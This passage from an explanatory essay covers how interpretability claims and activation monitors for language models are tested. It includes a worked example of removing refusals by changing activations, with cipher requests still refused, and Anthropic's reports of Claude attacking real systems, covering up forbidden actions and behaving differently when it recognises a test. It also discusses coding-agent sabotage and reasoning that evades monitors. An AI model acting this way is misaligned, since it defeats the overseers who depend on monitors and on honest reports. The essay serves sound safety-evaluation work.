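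One of the method's authors later judged that its main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability. This author doubts that anyone will explain a non-toy model very faithfully, and recommends judging interpretability techniques by their performance on practical tasks. A fault-injection campaign for a monitor largely follows that advice because it measures missed lies and false alarms, but a location claim still needs a test of whether the explanation is true.

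### Comparing circuits with random ones

Shi and colleagues turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests. First, the circuit alone should be as likely to outperform the full model on a random prompt as to underperform it. Second, knocking out the circuit should leave a model whose performance is statistically independent of the full model's. Third, the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. To test this, they added random paths, which they assumed were useless, to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a piece of one. Removing a connection from the original circuit should have a larger effect.

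Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two had been compiled into networks, and these behaved as the tests require. The other four came from trained models. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the tests of independence and minimality, and one for completing variable names in Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for choosing the right name and for completing a range of years with a later year, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. About half the connections in the circuit for years could be removed without making it match the model less closely.

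They also ran easier tests of whether a circuit matched the model better than random circuits did. The two GPT-2 circuits did significantly better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, so they were real findings, even though they fell short of the ideal.

These tests show why a campaign needs known positives. In the first two strict tests, a circuit passes if the test finds no significant difference or dependence, so a small or noisy test is easier to pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real flaw.

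### Checking each step

An explanation can predict the right answers while describing the wrong steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions (which they call axioms) to catch this. Testers first need a way to translate a network's activations into the terms of the explanation and back. They then check whether each step of the explanation predicts the network's internal state, and whether the output stays the same when the explanation's version of a step replaces the network's own. They make both checks for each step separately and again for all the steps up to that point, because small errors can accumulate. For each condition, they report an upper bound on the share of inputs that violate it.

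They applied this to a small network that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "*x*₀ or not *x*₂", and up to five variables. The network's first layer appeared to sort the formula into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second tested different combinations of true and false values. The team wrote two descriptions of these neurons. The simple one listed combinations that activate each neuron, and the detailed one also allowed combinations that suppress it.

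| Upper bound on the error rate | Detailed description | Simple description |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction of which neurons are active | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Final answer changes when the description replaces the neurons | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| The same, without artificially strong activations | 24.9% | 13.5% |

The simple description was much worse at predicting the neurons but slightly better at preserving the answer, so a test of answers alone would have ranked it higher. The replacement worked well only when the team set the active neurons to an artificially high value, which again shows that results can depend heavily on how testers inject a change.

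The result can also depend on how closely two states have to match. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They found no mismatches when they counted two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on later steps. When they compared numbers rounded to one decimal place, one of the steps never matched. Testers therefore need to define a match before they see the results.

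In their published studies, Redwood Research, Shi and colleagues, and Palumbo and colleagues have not yet applied these formal tests to refusal or deception. Their tasks have clear right answers, whereas a campaign about deception also has to allow for wrong labels.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a team wants to test a two-part claim about a chat model. The first part is that replacing the activation along the direction *r* at every layer with its value from a matched harmless request makes the model give coherent answers to at least 90 per cent of the dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. The second is that changes of the same size along other directions remove at most 5 per cent of refusals.

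The team decides in advance on *r*, the prompts, how to judge replies and the rule for reaching a verdict. It chooses six conditions and collects 300 distinct dangerous requests for each. It keeps only requests that the model refuses before the change, because the others have no refusal to remove.

If the true rate were exactly 90 per cent, the model would have a less than 5 per cent chance of answering 279 or more of 300 requests, and the same would be true of answering 260 or fewer. The team therefore treats 279 or more answers as support for the claim, 260 or fewer as refutation, and anything between as undecided. It accepts the claim only if all six conditions support it, so testing several conditions doesn't make a false claim more likely to pass, although it does make a true one more likely to fail.

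| Condition | Refusals that became coherent answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests in English | 291 of 300 (97.0%) | Supported |
| Long requests in English | 284 of 300 (94.7%) | Supported |
| English requests after rounding the weights | 288 of 300 (96.0%) | Supported |
| English requests after further training | 281 of 300 (93.7%) | Supported |
| Requests in other languages | 272 of 300 (90.7%) | Undecided |
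| Requests in cipher | 117 of 300 (39.0%) | Refuted |

The controls show no sign that the change broke the model. Changes of the same size along random directions removed 6 of 300 refusals (2 per cent, with an upper bound of about 4 per cent). The model gave good answers to 296 of 300 harmless requests after the change, compared with 298 before.

The claim as stated is false, because most refusals of requests in cipher survived. The team checks that the activation along *r* took the harmless value on those requests. If it did, something else in the model can produce a refusal. An average weighted by ordinary use would hide this failure if requests in cipher were rare, but someone seeking a dangerous answer can choose to write in cipher. For other languages, the result is so close to 90 per cent that the team would need about 5,500 requests at the same rate to show that it exceeds that limit.

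The team then narrows the claim to English, where all four conditions support it, and uses known positives to find out how strong that support is. It gives 20 copies of the model a second route to refusal, which responds to a different kind of English request in each copy. Another 20 copies receive the same amount of ordinary training. Testers who don't know which copies have the second route repeat the four English conditions on all 40. This takes 96,000 replies, compared with 3,600 for the six original conditions.

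The testers correctly reject the claim for 14 of the 20 copies with a second route. This is a coverage of 70 per cent, with a lower bound of about 49 per cent. In the other six copies, the second route responds to topics too rare among the test prompts to affect the result. The testers accept the claim for 19 of the 20 ordinary copies.

These results support the narrower claim about what happens when someone changes *r*. They are much weaker evidence that the model has no other route to refusal. Suppose the team had thought a second route as likely as not, and that natural routes are as easy to find as planted ones. After the four English conditions supported the claim, the probability of a second route would be

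0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.24

To bring this down to 5 per cent, the campaign would have to catch 95 per cent of second routes. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it does would take at least 59 altered copies with no misses.

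## What should be shown before anyone relies on such a claim?

In the worked example, a claim about refusal passed its tests, yet there was a 24 per cent chance that the model had another route to refusal. That evidence may be good enough for a researcher choosing the next experiment, but probably not for a developer who wants to switch off another safeguard. Safety standards require more evidence as the consequences of a mistake get worse.

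### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. Under it, engineers work out how much a safety function has to reduce a risk, then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The table shows what each level means for a function that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown.

| Level | Dangerous failures when needed | Who assesses the work |
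|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Another person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Another person or department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Another department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Another organisation |

A calculated failure probability may rest on optimistic data, so the standard also limits the design. One limit uses diagnostic coverage, the share of a part's dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. The standard calls 60 to 90 per cent low, 90 to 99 per cent medium, and anything higher high. Engineers combine this with the failures that are harmless anyway to get the safe failure fraction:

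SFF = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) / all failures

Suppose half of a part's failures are safe and its checks detect 90 per cent of the others. Its diagnostic coverage is then 90 per cent and its safe failure fraction is 95 per cent. Schneider Electric's *Hardware Fault Tolerance (HFT) and Safe Failure Fraction (SFF)* explains that the highest level that can be claimed for a system depends partly on both this fraction and the number of hardware faults the system can survive. For complex parts such as microprocessors, the limits are as follows.

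| Safe failure fraction | Survives no fault | Survives one fault | Survives two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Redundancy can therefore make up for weaker diagnostics only to a degree. The standard also has engineers account for common-cause failures. iTeh Standards' *EN 61508-6:2010* (2010), a summary of the standard's sixth part, lists a method for calculating their effect, though only for hardware.

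Nobody can give a language model's refusal mechanism a SIL in this way, because there are no failure rates for it and its faults are mostly not random hardware faults. The coverage bands are still useful for comparison. If no faults are missed, testers need 6 independent faults to show at least 60 per cent coverage at 95 per cent confidence, 29 for 90 per cent, and 299 for 99 per cent. In AuditBench, the agent with the most successful tool found the planted behaviour in 58 per cent of runs, just short of the lowest band.

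As in functional safety, the burden of proof also falls on whoever makes the claim. According to a handbook chapter from VDE Verlag, anyone claiming compliance with IEC 61508 must prove it, except for simple systems with reliable field experience. Language models don't fit that exception, because they are not simple and each new version has little field experience when it is released.

### Fault injection in cars

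The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 has its own four levels, from A to D. Engineers choose the level based on how badly a malfunction could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. The standard recommends fault injection for testing hardware safety mechanisms at levels A and B, and highly recommends it at C and D. It also sets targets for single faults that could cause the hazard without a safeguard stopping them. These should account for no more than 1 per cent of the relevant hardware failure rate at level D, and no more than 10 per cent at level B.

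Level D also requires an assessor who is independent of the developing department in management, resources and authority over the release. An assessor whose manager has promised a launch date might face pressure to accept weak evidence.

Both standards require engineers to analyse what a modification could affect, then repeat the relevant verification. They can skip any part of the system they show to be unaffected, which is often possible when a wiring diagram shows what connects to what. Showing this is much harder after further training, which can change millions of a model's weights at once.

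Two documents from 2024 extend this work to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers only guidance. A further project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, aims to turn such guidance into requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it have to argue that the AI is safe enough, and to consider wrong outputs that occur even though the hardware and code work as intended. Neither 2024 document sets a coverage target for a probe on a language model.

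### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can examine. A good safety case also records doubts, such as a test that used an older version of the system, and explains why each is acceptable or what would resolve it.

A developer who wants to let a coding agent work overnight without supervision might argue that the agent rarely attempts sabotage, that a probe flags most attempts, and that staff stop most flagged attempts before they do lasting harm. If the agent carries out ten million tasks a year and attempts sabotage in one task per million, it will make ten attempts a year. If the probe flags 80 per cent of them and staff stop 90 per cent of those, about 2.8 attempts will succeed. If the probe flags only 50 per cent, 5.5 will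 succeed. Even if the probe flagged every attempt, one a year would succeed because staff would fail to stop a tenth of them.

Writing out the argument shows how much of it depends on the probe. It also shows where an interpretability claim would not help, since better detection can't make staff respond faster.

In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published three sketches of possible components of a safety case for more dangerous future models, one of which relied on mechanistic interpretability. The sketches were hypothetical, so they illustrate what an argument might look like without showing that the evidence for it exists.

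Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of the structure of a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes its argument in eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Another is that the list of threats is sufficient, which resembles the assumption that a fault model is complete. A separate list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

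### Interpretability in Anthropic's release documents

Anthropic gave interpretability a limited role in its 2026 documents. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment by studying a model in isolation. It compared this to neuroscience, where researchers can't yet rule out that a person is lying. It therefore also considered the model's abilities, its training, its similarity to earlier models and the quality of the audits.

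Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged it likely, though not certain, that this work would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not consider this likely for misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied. Researchers also suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness and ran most of the important evaluations with and without this change.

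In an April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that an audit has many chances to find coherent misalignment, because the model's bad aims influence most of what it does. A model with context-dependent misalignment may be genuinely safe on almost every input, including adversarial ones, and misbehave only after a rare trigger. Anthropic relies more on monitoring and internal trial use for this second kind.

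Part of the work on Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One network turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked its main findings by other means, such as changing the prompt.

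The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 applied the method more widely. An AI investigator looked for places where the model's internals differed from the text it produced. In some cases, the model produced a long deliberation about whether to take a harmful action, while readings of its internals suggested that the choice was already settled. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

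The investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so this work provides little evidence about misconduct the monitoring missed. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" at about this time, but attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

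These documents support using interpretability to find problems and to check other tests, but they give much less support for using it to clear a model for release. They also describe only one company's practice.

### The December 2026 change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain every mechanism inside models. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents often want to know what influenced the model's decision, and the model's written reasoning may leave that out.

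Written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence. Lindsey cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Training mistakes can add to the problem. In 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the code that assigned rewards. This could have taught the model to write reasoning that looked good, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

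The change makes it more urgent to test monitoring claims, but it isn't evidence that the monitors work. A developer may switch to monitoring activations because the older method is failing, even if nobody has measured how much the new one misses.

### What outsiders can check

Outside reviewers can repeat experiments on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and versions of their tool for several of these models, so reviewers can test the method. But they can't repeat the tool's readings of Claude without access to Claude's activations.

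Anthropic (2025) gave the passages it redacted from the public version of its pilot risk report to METR, an independent evaluator, and to an internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Reading the redacted text lets a reviewer check whether it supports the report's conclusions, but doesn't let them run new experiments on the model.

Preparing for outside review can reveal mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the scan had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody would have known from the first three incidents that the scan was incomplete.

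Published figures can also omit what a reader most needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI judge, using readings of the model's internals, found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audit understates the risk in real use if awareness made the model behave better, and may overstate it if awareness made the model careless.

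Someone assessing a monitoring claim would need at least the probe, its threshold, the test cases and their labels. To assess a location or completeness claim, they would also need to make their own changes to the model's activations or weights. Developers could allow this on their own computers, without handing over the weights.

### Testing again after an update

The release documents show how easily the evidence about a model can be out of date. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its auditing methods on several deliberately misaligned models. In one exercise, a fully automated audit found 7 of 10 quirks planted in a 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. That is a coverage of 70 per cent, with a lower bound of about 39 per cent. Anthropic expected its newer methods to do better, but it hadn't fully repeated the exercises with its latest tools or on its most capable models, which are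 the most likely to evade detection.

A small retest may not detect a decline. Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies before an update and 90 per cent afterwards, so that it misses twice as many. Testers couldn't distinguish this drop from chance with 50 fresh cases each time, but they probably could with 300.

Changes such as a new system prompt, longer tasks or access to new tools call for a retest even when the weights stay the same. They alter the operational profile, so a probe that worked in short conversations may fail on an agent's hundredth step.

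### The dispute over value

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that dangerous behaviour is hard to rule out without interpretability because people can't see the mechanisms that would produce it. This also makes it hard to prove that a risk exists, which weakens the case for acting on it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reply that such understanding may be out of reach. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to use has to leave out nearly all of that, including the unusual cases where the danger often lies. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule.

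Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that tracing mechanisms has a poor track record, so they want less money spent on it and more on representation engineering. Google DeepMind spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

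Their point about unusual cases is a strong objection to completeness claims, because one unexplained route makes such a claim false. It is weaker against monitors, because a probe can be useful without explaining the model, provided testers measure its errors. Their preferred alternative needs the same tests, since it relies on directions much like those used to control refusal and detect deception, and those directions have failed in some new settings.

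A second group treats interpretability as one imperfect layer among several. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would judge its work by measurable progress on practical problems. The post's main example was the experiment that suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The post describes this as interpretability researchers repairing a broken evaluation, though the change may also have impaired the model's reasoning. Nanda, the team's leader, cites the same case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as evidence that simple steering can beat more complex methods.

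How much another layer helps depends on whether it fails independently of the others. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, defines a layer of protection as an independent mechanism that reduces risk, such as a relief valve or an alarm with a planned response. A probe trained on labels from the same judge used to train the other monitors would hardly meet that definition. *Returning to ARC* predicts that methods for preventing malicious behaviour by AI will fail together at some point, perhaps before AI is broadly superhuman. It still describes interpretability as useful for detecting misalignment, partly because the findings could justify interventions or regulation.

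Other researchers want engineers to be able to debug models like software, by tracing a failure to a mechanism, changing that mechanism without side effects, and proving that the failure can't recur on a precisely defined set of inputs. Engineers can prove that one routine in a web browser never reads the wrong part of memory, even though nobody can prove that the whole browser will never crash. Such a proof would support a completeness claim better than any sample of tests, though only for the inputs it covers. It is also the furthest from current practice, because published circuits in GPT-2 small have failed strict statistical tests and no one has a formal definition of a deceptive reply.

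Much of this disagreement is about which research to fund. Someone deciding whether to use a particular probe instead needs to know how many failures it catches that the existing checks miss. An experiment can measure that whichever side is right about the field's future.

### A proposed scale of evidence

The scheme below is a proposal that no standard or regulator has adopted. It follows IEC 61508 in requiring stronger evidence when a false claim could cause more harm.

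| Use of the claim | If the claim is false | Evidence needed | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Researchers waste time | An effect on new prompts that is clearly larger than the effect of matched random changes | The researchers |
| Extra monitor | Staff chase false alarms or feel safer than they are | Misses and false alarms in realistic use, and the share it catches of cases that other checks miss | A team that didn't build it |
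| Main safeguard | Nothing else reliably prevents the harm | All of the above, at least 99% coverage for every listed class of fault, and a search for other routes that also finds planted ones | An outside organisation with access to the model's internals |

A finding used as a research lead needs retesting only when someone wants to build on it. An extra monitor needs retesting after any further training or major change in use, and the other safeguards must stay as strong as they were. A main safeguard should be retested before the changed model goes into use.

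The figure of 99 per cent comes from the highest band of diagnostic coverage in IEC 61508, and a developer might need a higher figure if the possible harm is catastrophic. With ten classes of fault, showing 99 per cent coverage of each class at 95 per cent confidence would take 2,990 independent cases, 299 per class, without a miss. Even then, the result covers only faults on the list, so outsiders should spend part of their time looking for faults the developer left out.

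A claim can move down this table without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a developer adds an activation probe as a backup to a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. Two versions later, the model writes down less of its reasoning, and the older monitor misses more. The probe is now the main safeguard, but the evidence for it is still only enough for a backup. To catch this, the developer would have to record which safeguards each claim supports and review the probe whenever another safeguard gets weaker.
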